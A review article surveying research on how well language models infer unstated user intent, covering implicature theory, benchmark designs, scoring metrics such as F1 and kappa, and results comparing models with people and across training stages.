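# How well language models infer what users want but do not say: the evidence

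## What is unstated intent, and how can a model be tested on it?

Large language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and so do agents, which use tools to do things like edit files or change a phone's settings. People instruct these systems in ordinary language and usually leave out a good part of what they want. User intent is what a person wants from a request, including the goal it serves and the limits the person takes for granted. Unstated intent is the part that the request does not express.

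In *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discuss the request "Delete old documents to free up space". Literally, it asks for old documents to be removed. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter argue that it also implicitly excludes active projects and files without a backup. This user states a goal, which many users don't, but may have a further goal behind it. If the user needs room for a system update, emptying the trash folder might work just as well as deleting documents.

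An agent can go wrong in two ways with such a request. If it deletes the largest old files and one of them is the only copy of a thesis, it makes an over-literal error, following the words but missing a requirement the user took for granted. If it also clears out the photo library because photos take up space, it makes an over-liberal error, acting on a wish or permission the user did not have in mind.

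### Meaning more than the words

In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher H. P. Grice (1975) introduced the term "implicature" for something a speaker conveys without saying it. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party and she replies "I have to work". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Barb says only that she has to work, but she means by it that she is not going. Grice explained that people normally cooperate in conversation, so they expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the moment requires. Barb's reply would be irrelevant unless she thought that work ruled out the party; she knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from drawing the conclusion. If Alan had asked what she was doing today, the same reply would have told him only that she was going to work. Barb can also cancel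 the implicature by adding "But I might be able to leave early." The main problem with the theory is that the same reasoning also predicts implicatures that speakers don't intend. "Some athletes smoke" usually conveys that not all of them do, but the same steps would show that it conveys "not several", which hardly anyone means by it. Grice's account therefore describes what a hearer has to infer better than it describes how to infer it.

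An indirect request is a request phrased as something else. In *Indirect speech acts* (1979), the philosopher John Searle described a speaker who means what he says and also means something more. "I want you to do it" is a statement, but its main purpose is to get the hearer to do it. "Can you pass the salt?" does the same with a question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts*, hearers may be able to recognise such requests in the same way as implicatures, by inferring the best explanation of why the speaker said this. The entry also notes that someone who asks whether you intend to quit smoking may hope that you will without suggesting it. To make a request, the speaker must intend one and give the hearer a fair chance of noticing it. A home assistant has to make the same distinction when a user says "It's cold in here", which may be a request to turn up the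 heating or just a remark.

An underspecified instruction omits information needed to carry it out as the user wants, whereas Alan has what he needs to understand Barb. An agent told to delete "old" documents may have no way to tell whether a file's age depends on when it was created or when someone last opened it, so it must look for evidence, guess or ask. Longer instructions can have the same problem. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) gives the example of a developer whose detailed instructions for a trip-advising chatbot cover its task, its tone and even a ban on making transactions, but not whether it should warn travellers about the weather or remind them about visas. Such omissions matter more for the developer, whose instructions have to work for every traveller, than for a person chatting for herself, who can try again until an answer suits her.

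Researchers define underspecification differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from ambiguity, where the words themselves allow more than one reading. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) also counts unclear words and references as underspecification, along with questions whose answer depends on the perspective one takes. Its title is an example, since it doesn't specify which championship is meant or whether "richest" refers to revenue or the owner's wealth. Two studies of how models handle "underspecified" requests may therefore be measuring rather different things.

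### How a chat model is made

Developers first train a base model only to predict text. It has no particular disposition to help. Given the line "How do I free up space on my laptop?", it may continue with an answer or with more questions like those on a forum page, since both are plausible text.

The next stage is instruction tuning, which trains the model further on examples of instructions with good responses. Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, separate models whose trainers wrote one instruction for a whole dataset from models whose trainers wrote a new instruction for each example, which makes the training examples much more varied.

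Developers then usually train the model on human preferences. In the standard version, people compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one, the developer trains a second model to predict those choices, and the chat model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Unstated wishes can influence this training because a rater may prefer an answer for its brevity or caution when the request asked for neither. But the rater is often not the person who wrote the request, and so also has to guess what the user wanted.

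Reasoning models get further training in working through a problem at length before they answer, largely through rewards on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. A model could use this extra reasoning to consider what the user may have meant, but the training may not teach it to, because problems with checkable answers tend to state their requirements in full.

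Companies seldom publish exactly how they train their models. Ruis and colleagues, for example, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the precise method behind the instruction-tuned models they tested. This makes it hard to attribute one commercial model's advantage over another to any single step of the training.

### The main kinds of test

In the simplest format, a model chooses the intended meaning. Ruis and colleagues took exchanges like Barb's from an existing collection and turned each into a pair of sentences. In one pair, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?", Juan responds "I have to work", and the sentence ends either "which means no" or "which means yes". The two versions are otherwise identical, and the researchers counted an item as correct if the model assigned the sensible version a higher probability. They used 600 such items and six wordings of the prompt, because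 models are sensitive to phrasing. For two OpenAI models that did not expose their probabilities, they had the model print "yes" or "no" instead. The comparison of probabilities is lenient, as Ruis and colleagues acknowledge, since "no" only has to be more probable than "yes", even if the model would prefer another word. The format shows whether a model can recognise an implied answer when given the alternatives. It is harder to test this way whether a model acts on the implication unprompted in the middle of a chat.

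Another way to test a model is to give an agent a task with a hidden requirement and observe what it does. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter write each scenario as a short file that lists the apps, files and devices in a small world. A second language model simulates that world and returns the result of each action the agent takes. The agent receives the request and a description of the objects, but not the rules that make some actions harmful. For a deletion task, one condition might be that the agent checked the backup service before it deleted anything. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' outputs, compares the agent's actions with a list of such conditions, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them.

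The requirements in this test come from people imagining a user. An author refined each scenario, and two other reviewers had to agree that the expectation was widely shared. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed completely. This makes the set useful for telling models apart, but its pass rates don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary use.

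Some tests measure whether a model asks a clarifying question, which is a question to the user to settle what was meant, before it acts. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) cuts a complete request, "What is the weather in Pittsburgh?", to "What is the weather?" The weather tool cannot run without a place, so the experimenters know exactly what is missing. Real gaps are often less clear. On a phone that knows its location, for example, "What is the weather?" is a complete request. A model can also respond reasonably to a gap without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines agents that search for material and write research reports, and sorts their behaviour into three classes: the agent answers without noticing the omission, notices it and states an assumption, or stops and asks.

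When several details are missing, testers also want to know whether the model asks for the right ones and stops at the right time. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game. The model is told that an animal can swim and has to work out whether it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it is a shark, one question about gills identifies it. A turtle is harder because the model has to ask about gills to rule out the shark, feathers to rule out the penguin and eggs to rule out the dolphin. (They give the penguin as their hard case, but a single question about feathers would identify it.) They test the same starting clues with each possible answer, so a model cannot do well by always naming the most likely animal. They also record whether the model gathered enough facts to determine the answer, separately from whether its answer was right, because a lucky guess can hide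 poor questioning.

In the test format closest to everyday use, a model guesses a real user's reasons. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people to chat with an assistant about tasks they chose and write private notes as they went. Each note gives either a reason for sending a message or a reaction to the assistant's reply, and the assistant never sees it. In one conversation, a user asks for help preparing for a trip. The message looks like any other travel query, but the note shows that the user is an inexperienced international traveller who is anxious about the trip. The assistant sends a standard checklist. The user privately finds it generic and is annoyed that it doesn't mention the conference they are travelling for, but their next message just asks for a structured breakdown. A tester can give a model the visible conversation and compare its guess with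 the note. The comparison takes some judgement, since both are free text and will rarely match word for word. Most collections of conversations have no such notes, and the true intent behind a request is often unknown.

### Reading the scores

Chance level is the score from random guessing, which is 50% on the yes-or-no items and 25% on a question with four options. Tests where the model writes its own answer or acts in a simulated world have no obvious chance level. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test under comparable conditions. Ruis and colleagues used twenty annotators, five for each item, and reported both the average score and the best annotator's score. Some of their items allow more than one interpretation, so they did not expect any model to beat the best annotator, and 100% would be the wrong target.

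Simple accuracy misleads when one answer is much commoner than the other. Take 100 requests, of which 20 lack a detail that the model needs. A model that never asks a question treats 80 of them correctly. Now take a model that asks about 30 requests, 15 of which really are incomplete. It also treats 80 correctly, the 15 plus the 65 complete requests that it leaves alone, and yet the two models behave nothing alike. The F1 score tells them apart by combining precision, the share of the model's questions that were needed (15 of 30, or 0.5), with recall, the share of needed questions that it asked (15 of 20, or 0.75):

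F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6

The model that never asks has a recall of zero, and its F1 score is zero by convention.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement between two labellers for chance. Researchers need it when third-party annotators, outside readers who did not write the requests, label what each requester probably meant. The formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

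where p_o is the share of items on which the two labellers agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck, given how often each uses each label. Suppose two annotators sort 100 messages into "wants information" and "wants something done". Both choose "information" for 60 messages and both choose "something done" for 20, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%, so p_o is 0.80. Each of them used "information" 70 times and "something done" 30 times, so luck alone would produce agreement on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the messages. Kappa is then 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If nearly every message falls under one label, kappa can drop to zero or below even when the annotators agree nine times in ten. It also measures agreement and nothing else: two annotators who share the same mistaken idea of what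 the users wanted will score a perfect 1.

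## Do models understand hints, indirect requests and implied answers?

Most direct comparisons between language models and people on implied meaning use quizzes in which a short story ends with a remark and the reader picks what the speaker meant. In late 2023 the strongest model on one such quiz did as well as people. Models have done worse where the same sentence can be either a hint or a plain statement, and worse still where the reply is silence. The quiz format also signals that there is something to interpret, which a user's message usually doesn't.

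### One item and its wrong answers

Nate is on his way out of the house when his wife points to a full garbage bag and says, "Are you going out?" The reader has to choose what she means:

- She would like him to take the garbage with him.
- She is asking about his plans.
- She would like him to invite friends over.
- She would like him to be with the family more.

Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, put this question and others like it to seven models. The answer about the garbage is the intended one. The answer about his plans is the literal one, and a reader who picks it has understood the words but missed the request. The answers about friends and family are distractors, linked to the story only by a loose association or a shared word, and a reader who picks one of them hasn't followed the story.

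The quiz covers seven kinds of language, with 20 to 40 items each: indirect requests, white lies, irony, metaphor, jokes, pairs of sentences that may or may not belong together, and replies that break Grice's rules of conversation. In one such reply, a woman praises the latte when her friend asks about the man she was with last night. Floyd and colleagues had already put nearly identical questions to 374 people. Hu and colleagues gave the models each item with the options in five different orders, and counted the option number to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

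The three smallest models scored at chance level. The three strongest beat chance almost everywhere and came close to people on some kinds of item. All the models struggled most with jokes, irony and evasive replies. The best known of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, chose people's preferred punchline only 55% of the time. When people got an item wrong, they usually chose the literal answer and rarely a distractor. Text-davinci-002 made the same kind of mistake more often, and two middling models preferred the literal answer to the intended one. When the better models got an item wrong, they had usually read it too literally, so they seem to have understood what the sentences said.

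Two further tests by Hu and colleagues make the scores for indirect requests somewhat less impressive. In the first, they removed the stories, leaving just the remark and the question, and tested the best three models again along with 30 people. Accuracy dropped sharply on irony but much less on indirect requests, for people as well as models. "I am getting cold" is so familiar as a request that a reader hardly needs the situation. In the second, they shuffled the words in the stories. The models still did reasonably well on most kinds of item, which suggests that they were relying partly on particular words. Hu and colleagues didn't test people on the shuffled stories, though they expected that people would do worse.

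The comparison put the people at a disadvantage, because Floyd and colleagues had asked them, but not the models, to answer as quickly as possible.

### Two verdicts on the same hint test

*CogToM* (2026), a collection of psychological tests adapted for language models, traces the hinting task to Corcoran and colleagues in 1995. In this task, the participant reads about a social situation and infers a speaker's true intention from an indirect hint.

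*Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) reports two conflicting results. Brunet-Gouet and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored 40 to 45% and GPT-4 about 67%, and GPT-4 needed extra prompting to answer more accurately. Neurotypical adults score about 80%, and people with schizophrenia scored about 69% in an earlier study. A second group found that GPT-4 scored nearly 100%, ahead of both people and GPT-3.5 at about 90%. The second result is probably from Strachan and colleagues (2024).

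The two groups' scores differ by about 33 points for GPT-4 and by at least 45 for GPT-3.5. The scores alone don't explain why. Companies update models without changing their names, and research teams word prompts differently and mark open-ended answers more or less strictly. Even the human baselines differ by ten points. People can therefore cite published scores to claim either that GPT-4 takes hints better than humans do or that it does no better than patients known to have difficulty with them.

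Any study that reuses the published hinting stories also risks leakage. The test is old, so the stories and their answers may have been in a model's training data, and the model may be remembering the answers instead of working them out.

### GPT-4 and the sitcom

The clearest case of a model matching people comes from a Chinese study. *Do Large Language Models Understand Conversational Implicature* (Yue, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 dialogues from *My Own Swordsman*, a sitcom about the staff of an inn in the Ming dynasty. In one, a girl called Wei complains that she has finally sneaked out of her parents' house and now has to put up with more nagging. When her listener picks up on the word "sneaked", Wei claims she meant skating, which shares a Chinese character with sneaking, and adds that the capital is covered in ice. The intended answer is that she let something slip and is trying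 to cover it up. One wrong answer takes her literally and says she skated out of her home, and another says she left because she was afraid of the cold.

| | Correct answers (chance level 25%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94.0% |
| Ten students, on 32 of the items | 93.1% |
| CausalLM (14B) | 78.5% |
| text-davinci-003 | 56.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 55.0% |
| BLOOMZ (7.1B) | 52.5% |
| Chinese-Alpaca-2 and OpenBuddy-Llama2 (13B each) | 41.5% and 42.5% |
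| text-davinci-002 | 24.0% |

Yue and colleagues tested the OpenAI models in November 2023. Text-davinci-002, which had scored over 60% on Hu and colleagues' English quiz, did no better than guessing on the sitcom test, which is evidently harder. Each newer GPT model mistook the literal meaning for the implied one less often, and GPT-4 hardly ever did. The two weakest open models, with 13 billion parameters each, chose the distractors more often than the others did.

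The tie between GPT-4 and people at the top is approximate. GPT-4's 94% is 188 items out of 200, with a margin of error of about three points either way. The human score comes from ten undergraduates at one university and 32 items, so the true human score on the whole set could easily be a few points higher or lower. GPT-4 was still in the same range as people. Leakage probably matters less here than with the hinting task, because Yue and colleagues wrote the questions and options themselves, though GPT-4 may well have trained on the scripts or on fans' explanations of the jokes.

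They also made the dialogues easier to follow than the original show. They put background information in brackets at the start, dropped anything that depended on slang, and had three doctoral students in linguistics check that readers could work out the intended meaning from the excerpt alone. Real users' hints come without that help. The results also come from a single quiz. *PUB* (2024), a broader benchmark from the same year, concluded that models had not yet reached human level and that their scores varied considerably from task to task.

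### When the same sentence may or may not be a hint

A model could do well on the quizzes so far by always looking for a hidden meaning, because every question has one. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, prevented this by using pairs of stories that end in the same sentence. In one story, Younghee asks her husband what the weather is like and he answers, "It's nice outside." In the other, he has been lying on the sofa all day at the weekend, and she says the same words to him as a suggestion.

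There are 120 such pairs, or 240 items. For each one the reader picks a label for what the speaker is doing, such as "suggesting" or "providing information". One label fits the hint, one fits the plain statement, and the other two are random. A model that took everything at face value would get every plain statement right and every hint wrong. Koo and colleagues ran 12 models from 2023 and 2024 three times each, and gave the same test to 52 Koreans aged 20 to 30 who had not studied linguistics. These are some of the scores:

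| | Plain statements | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| People | 75% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69% | 75% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 58% |
| Mistral-large | 84% | 56% |
| Mistral-medium | 88% | 46% |
| Solar (10.7B) | 84% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 37% |

GPT-4 beat people on plain statements only because it favoured the literal reading whether or not the story supported it. Eleven of the twelve models did this, and they scored on average 32 points lower on hints than on plain statements. Most models' wrong answers were the other reading of the same sentence, so they had understood the words but misjudged the situation. Claude 3 Opus was the only model that, like people, did slightly better on hints, and it scored 72% overall, not far below people's 78%.

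People scored lower on plain statements, and some of their mistakes may have come from hearing hints the researchers had not intended. An assistant that did this would be reading too much into users' words, the opposite of GPT-4's mistake.

Hints that ask the listener to do something were the hardest, and they are also the ones that matter most for an assistant. People got 72% of them right and Claude 3 Opus 63%, while ten of the other models scored between 14% and 38%. (The published figures for GPT-4 on this breakdown repeat those of another model and don't fit its total, so they are best ignored.)

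Some of the difficulty comes from the answer key. In one item, a member of staff tells people queuing outside a restaurant, "It's sold out." According to the key, this is a suggestion to eat somewhere else. All 52 people and all 12 models said that the speaker was providing information. Koo and colleagues mark all these answers wrong, but with such complete agreement, the key is more likely to be wrong. When a speaker pointed at an air conditioner and said "It's too cold", 51 of the 52 people and ten of the 12 models recognised a request.

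A doubtful answer key lowers the human score, so that score is a poor standard for judging whether a model has reached human level. The doubt matters less for the gap between models' results on plain statements and on hints, because people were scored against the same key and showed no such gap.

### Letting a crowd set the answer

When a test's answer key is doubtful, one way to settle the answers is to use the interpretation most people choose. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages like those people send to chatbots and asked 51 participants to sort them by what the writer wanted: information, guidance, or a response to a feeling. For example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" contains no question but hints that the writer wants help.

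The participants often disagreed: 72% of them chose the most common label on the typical message, and only 43% did on the least clear one. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41 on a version of kappa for many labellers. GPT-4o chose the most common label for 26 of the 30 messages, GPT-4 for 22, Mistral 7B for 16, Llama 2 for 15 and GPT-3.5 for 10, which is the number expected from guessing among three labels. GPT-4o therefore matched the most common label at least as reliably as a typical participant did.

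With only thirty messages, though, GPT-4o's 87% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 95%, and its lead over GPT-4 could be luck. The smaller models' poor results are more convincing. For hints at a wish for guidance, the scores of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B had almost no relation to how strongly people favoured that label. Hota and Jokinen also point out that they wrote the messages to fit the three labels. Real users don't do this, so their messages would probably be harder for both people and models to sort.

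### Replies without words

People also hint without saying anything. Eo and Lim (2026), in *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning*, built 50 everyday scenarios in which one person speaks and the other replies in four ways: an indirect remark, silence (written as three dots), an emoji, or a movement described in brackets. In one, A is looking for somebody to help with a house move at the weekend, and B's indirect remark is "Oh, my legs hurt."

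The silent version has five answer options: B is politely refusing, which is the intended answer; B has nothing to say; B is signalling agreement; A wants help with moving, which means relocating to a different place; and, the vaguest, A has asked something and B hasn't responded. Eo and Lim gave the test to 15 models and to six students from four countries.

When B replied in words, ten of the 15 models got at least 90% right, compared with 99% for the students. Some of these models were tiny by current standards, and one with 3.8 billion parameters got a perfect score, so the spoken hints must have been very easy. When B replied without words, the students still got 91%, but the best model, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, got 76%. OpenAI's o3 got 73%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 54% and GPT-4o 46%. Guessing would give 20%. The models did best on movements, averaging 67%, followed by emojis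 at 51% and silence at 45%.

Sampling error doesn't explain this large gap. Even if the three wordless versions of each scenario count as one item, leaving only 50 items, the margin of error on o3's score is about 12 points, and o3 trails the students by 18.

Eo and Lim looked closely at three models and found that in over half of their mistakes, the models chose the vague option, which in the silent scenario amounts to saying that B didn't answer. That is true but doesn't interpret the silence, and the instructions asked for the option that best captured the underlying intent. Perhaps the models misjudged what sort of answer the question called for and could have interpreted the silence if pressed. Some of the other results fit this explanation. A few solved examples in the prompt raised the larger models' scores, and examples show what kind of answer is wanted as well as how to find it.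 Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 30 points. However, the students had the same instructions and rarely chose the vague option.

Eo and Lim based the scenarios partly on GPT-4o's output and screened the items with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini. People then reviewed only the items that both models had marked down, so a scenario with two defensible answers could have been missed. There can't have been many, though, because the students agreed well with one another (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

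The newest models in this test came out in the first half of 2025, and the other comparisons with people used older ones. Systems released since then may have closed the gap with people. Testing them on the older quizzes would be less reliable, because Hu and colleagues, Yue and colleagues and Koo and colleagues all made their items public, and later models may have trained on them. Such training can only raise a model's score, so it casts doubt on results showing that a model has caught up with people, but not on results showing that it lags behind.

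### Reading too little into a story

The tests described so far all offer ready-made answers. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) had models write down whatever they could infer from a sentence. If a sentence says that Alex handed Sam a towel, a reader may infer that Sam was wet and that Alex wanted to help. The model listed such inferences as short statements, then reviewed its own list and removed any that the sentence didn't support.

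De Santis and colleagues had Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini write statements based on 30 sentences and label each statement. Half the sentences were about social situations and half were short and factual. Then 280 people labeled the statements as stated in the sentence, deducible from it, or wrong. The majority label matched the model's for 56% to 75% of the statements, depending on the model and the type of sentence. Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was between 0.25 and 0.46.

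The models were much stricter than people on the social sentences. Mistral Large 2 rejected 22.5% of its statements as wrong, while people rejected 7% of the same statements. People rejected 1.5% of GPT-4o mini's statements, far fewer than the model did. The models were also more cautious than people about the order of events in the social sentences, answering "no clear relation" a third of the time, compared with 7% for people. People were stricter about which inferences to accept on the factual sentences than on the social ones, and the difference from the models was no longer statistically significant.

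This resembles the Korean result, with models holding back where people fill in the social background. But De Santis and colleagues' prompt included examples of what does and doesn't count as deducible, which strongly influenced how strict the models were. Different examples might have made the models more generous. University students judged the social sentences and paid online workers judged the factual ones, so the change in people's strictness may come from the difference in participants rather than the sentences.

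The participants added many inferences that the models had missed, typically 13 to 16 per social sentence, mostly about what must have happened before, what would happen next and what the characters were like. The number is high at least partly because about 34 people worked on each list, and together they will think of more inferences than one model does in one attempt.

### From spotting a hint to acting on it

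Someone who hints that the garbage is full wants the listener to take it out, not to identify the hint as an indirect request. None of the quizzes measures whether a model responds to a hint the way the person wants, and there is little evidence that recognising a hint leads to a good response.

Explaining a hint can be harder for a model than recognising it. Yue and colleagues had five models explain the implied meaning of 32 of the sitcom dialogues in their own words, and 15 linguistics students rated the explanations from 1 to 5. CausalLM, which came second to GPT-4 on the quiz, scored 2.3 for how reasonable its explanations were. GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 20 points behind CausalLM on the quiz, scored 3.2, and GPT-4 scored 4.2. GPT-4 made mistakes too. In one scene, a woman who wants her drunk brother to stop drinking tells him sarcastically that surely he can finish an enormous quantity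 of liquor in one go. GPT-4 identified the sarcasm but explained the remark as a challenge over how much he could drink.

Koo and colleagues also collected free-form explanations from four models. The scores were much higher than those on their quiz, with 90 out of 100 for Claude 3 Opus and 76 for the weakest model. They are hard to use because the paper's abstract gives Claude 3 Opus 65%, and because the marking scheme gives a middling score to a model that gets the literal meaning right but the intention wrong, which is the mistake the quiz was meant to catch.

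Hota and Jokinen came closest to testing how models respond. They had five models reply to each of their 30 messages twice, once with only the message and once with a short description of the kind of intent it carried and what a writer of such a message wants. Then 84 people rated a selection of the replies for relevance and quality, without seeing the two versions side by side. They rated the replies written with the description higher on both.

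The analysis found no sign that the benefit differed between the five models, which ranged from GPT-4o to small open ones. GPT-4o had sorted nearly all the same messages correctly when asked to. If it really did benefit as much as the rest, that would mean a model can identify what a user is hinting at and still not use it in an ordinary reply. But the study had limited power to detect differences between five models. The description also told the model what to aim for, as well as naming the intent, and this could improve a reply even if the model had already understood the message.

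In a follow-up, 29 new participants compared pairs of replies side by side and preferred the ones written with the description more often than not. Hota and Jokinen had picked the ten pairs from those where the earlier ratings differed by more than two points, so the result is weak evidence about typical replies. In both experiments, participants judged replies to messages the researchers had made up. They did not have the problems described, such as a slow laptop, so they could not say whether the advice was what they had hoped for.

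## Did larger models and instruction tuning improve the inference?

Larger models and instruction-tuned models infer implied answers better, but the gains are uneven. In the first broad comparison, from 2022, base models of every size scored close to chance, and only one kind of instruction tuning seemed to help. More recent base models score much higher without tuning. Supervised tuning still adds several points, but later training stages add almost nothing on the same test. Long reasoning improves some inferences but makes models more literal about others.

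### The 2022 experiment

In the yes-or-no test by Ruis and colleagues, a model gets an item right if it gives the sensible reading of an indirect reply a higher probability than the opposite reading. People averaged 86.2%, and guessing would score 50%. In some runs, they started the prompt with a few solved examples, taken from 118 items that were not among the 600 test items.

They sorted the models into four groups: base models; BlenderBot, which had further training on conversations; T0 and Flan-T5, which had instruction tuning with one instruction per dataset; and commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere, which had instruction tuning with one instruction per example. Ruis and colleagues tested several sizes of most models and reported the best size of each. These are some of the results:

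| | Training after text prediction | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | One instruction per example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| Cohere-command (52B) | One instruction per example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| Flan-T5 (11B) | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| T0 (11B) | One instruction per dataset | 55.6% | 47.0% |
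| BlenderBot (2.7B) | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| GPT-3 (175B) | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere (52B) | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |

Models tuned with one instruction per dataset performed about as well as the base models. Training on conversations did no better, though BlenderBot was so small that its results are weak evidence about conversational training in general.

The solved examples greatly helped GPT-3 and Cohere's tuned model. To find out why, Ruis and colleagues gave two of the tuned models examples with random answers, and accuracy did not drop. The examples therefore seem to show a model the form of answer to give, not how to interpret an indirect reply. Scores without examples probably understate what some models can infer.

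Without examples in the prompt, size made little difference except in OpenAI's text-001 series, which rose from 56.5% for the smallest of its four versions to 72.3% for the largest. With examples, Cohere's tuned models and some base models also improved with size, and the tuned models improved faster. Cohere's tuned models gained 0.15 points per billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) between 6 and 52 billion, while GPT-3 gained 0.04 between 6.7 and 175 billion. Ruis and colleagues extended these slopes in a straight line to estimate that Cohere's tuned series would match the average person at 125 billion parameters and GPT-3 at 642 billion. Each estimate rests on only two model sizes, and much smaller models have since come close to the human score.

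GPT-4 reached that score only with step-by-step prompting, which raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 86.5%. In this method, the five solved examples spell out their reasoning and the model writes out its own before answering. One exchange that models kept getting wrong was "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" and "You can't rely on it." According to the answer key, the reply means yes, there is a bus. GPT-4 got this wrong under all six wordings of the prompt without step-by-step reasoning and right under five of them with it. But the same method lowered text-davinci-001's accuracy by seven points and did not improve Cohere's tuned model.

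GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mostly from replies that mean the same thing in almost any situation, such as "Some" in answer to "You know all these people?", which means no. The two models did about equally well on replies whose meaning depends on the situation, such as "I've gotta get up early" in answer to "Want to stay for a nightcap?" Much of what users leave unsaid depends on their situation, so GPT-4's higher total score is weaker evidence than it seems of a better ability to infer what users want.

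### How strong is the case for instruction tuning?

Ruis and colleagues concluded that tuning with one instruction per example probably made the difference, because the ten models in the successful group, from two companies, had this kind of tuning and the other models did not. They could not be certain because the companies were secretive about training. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) object in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines* that the successful models may have shared other things as well, such as training on human preferences, which OpenAI used for some of its models.

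The cleanest comparison is between Cohere's two 52-billion-parameter models, because Cohere made the tuned one from the base one. The tuned model led by ten points with five solved examples, but by less than two without examples, which is less than the variation between prompt wordings. So tuning probably helped, but how much depends on the prompt. Cohere had no version tuned with one instruction per dataset, so we can't tell from this pair whether the greater variety of instructions caused the gain. The evidence on that comes from Flan-T5 and T0, which differ from Cohere's model in size and training data as well as in the kind of instructions. Ruis and colleagues found that tuned Cohere models beat other models of similar size, so size alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

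GPT-4's score is hard to compare with most of the others because Ruis and colleagues tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT differently. They scored these two models on the word each printed instead of on probabilities. All six prompts also told the two models to answer yes or no, while only half of the prompts did so for the other models. Scoring the printed word is stricter, but the clearer instruction may help, so the net effect on the comparison is unknown. GPT-4's ten-point lead over text-davinci-001 could come from size, better data or different tuning, and OpenAI has kept GPT-4's size secret.

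### Newer base models need less help

Yu and colleagues reran the same test on newer base models, without solved examples. They included OLMo-2, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose training is public. It scored 71.7% with 7 billion parameters, 70.5% with 13 billion and 75.5% with 32 billion. Even the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 63.8%, six points above the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Text prediction alone can therefore teach a model a good deal about implied answers, and the near-chance scores of 2022 reflected the base models of the time.

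The reason for the improvement is less clear. Yu and colleagues credit both model size and the amount of training text, which is 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Qwen3 and 4 to 6 trillion for OLMo-2. The Qwen3 models were all trained on the same text, and the larger ones did better. Across families, the amount of text doesn't predict the result. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 beat the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 on Yu and colleagues' test, but OLMo-2 scored more than four points higher on Ruis and colleagues' test. The newer models may also have seen the test items in training, because the collection they come from has been public since 2020 and Ruis and colleagues published their version online.

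### Following a model through its training

Researchers can't tell which stage of training produced a skill in a commercial model, but they can with some open models, because the developers publish a copy from each stage. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, scored these copies on items from Ruis and colleagues' test. The researchers put four solved examples in the prompt and allowed no reasoning before the answer. They also measured how often each copy took "some" to mean "some but not all", as people usually do.

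| | Base | Supervised tuning | Preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Implied yes or no, correct** | | | | |
| OLMo-3-Think | 67.0% | 76.8% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| OLMo-2 (7B) | 69.8% | 73.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Tülu 3 (8B) | – | 76.5% | 73.7% | 75.8% |
| **"Some" taken as "not all"** | | | | |
| OLMo-3-Think | 75.6% | 39.7% | 53.8% | 32.1% |
| OLMo-2 (7B) | 43.6% | 42.3% | 37.2% | 24.4% |
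| Tülu 3 (8B) | – | 46.2% | 14.1% | 14.1% |

Supervised tuning raised accuracy on implied answers by almost ten points in one model family and by three or four in the other. Preference tuning and the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed accuracy little. The small losses after supervised tuning may be noise, since the standard deviations were as high as four points. Applying reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the OLMo-3 base model did not change its accuracy.

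This partly fits Ruis and colleagues' result, since supervised tuning helps here too. Only OLMo-2 gained less than the ten points they found for Cohere. In OLMo-3, the tuning examples were texts of step-by-step reasoning, so the result doesn't show that varied instructions in particular produce the gain. Kou and colleagues also caution that comparing stages shows when a change appeared, but not what caused it.

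The same training made all three families less likely to take "some" to mean "some but not all". Most of the drop came during supervised tuning in OLMo-3 and during preference tuning in Tülu 3. A model can thus get better at working out that "I have to work" declines an invitation while taking "some" more literally.

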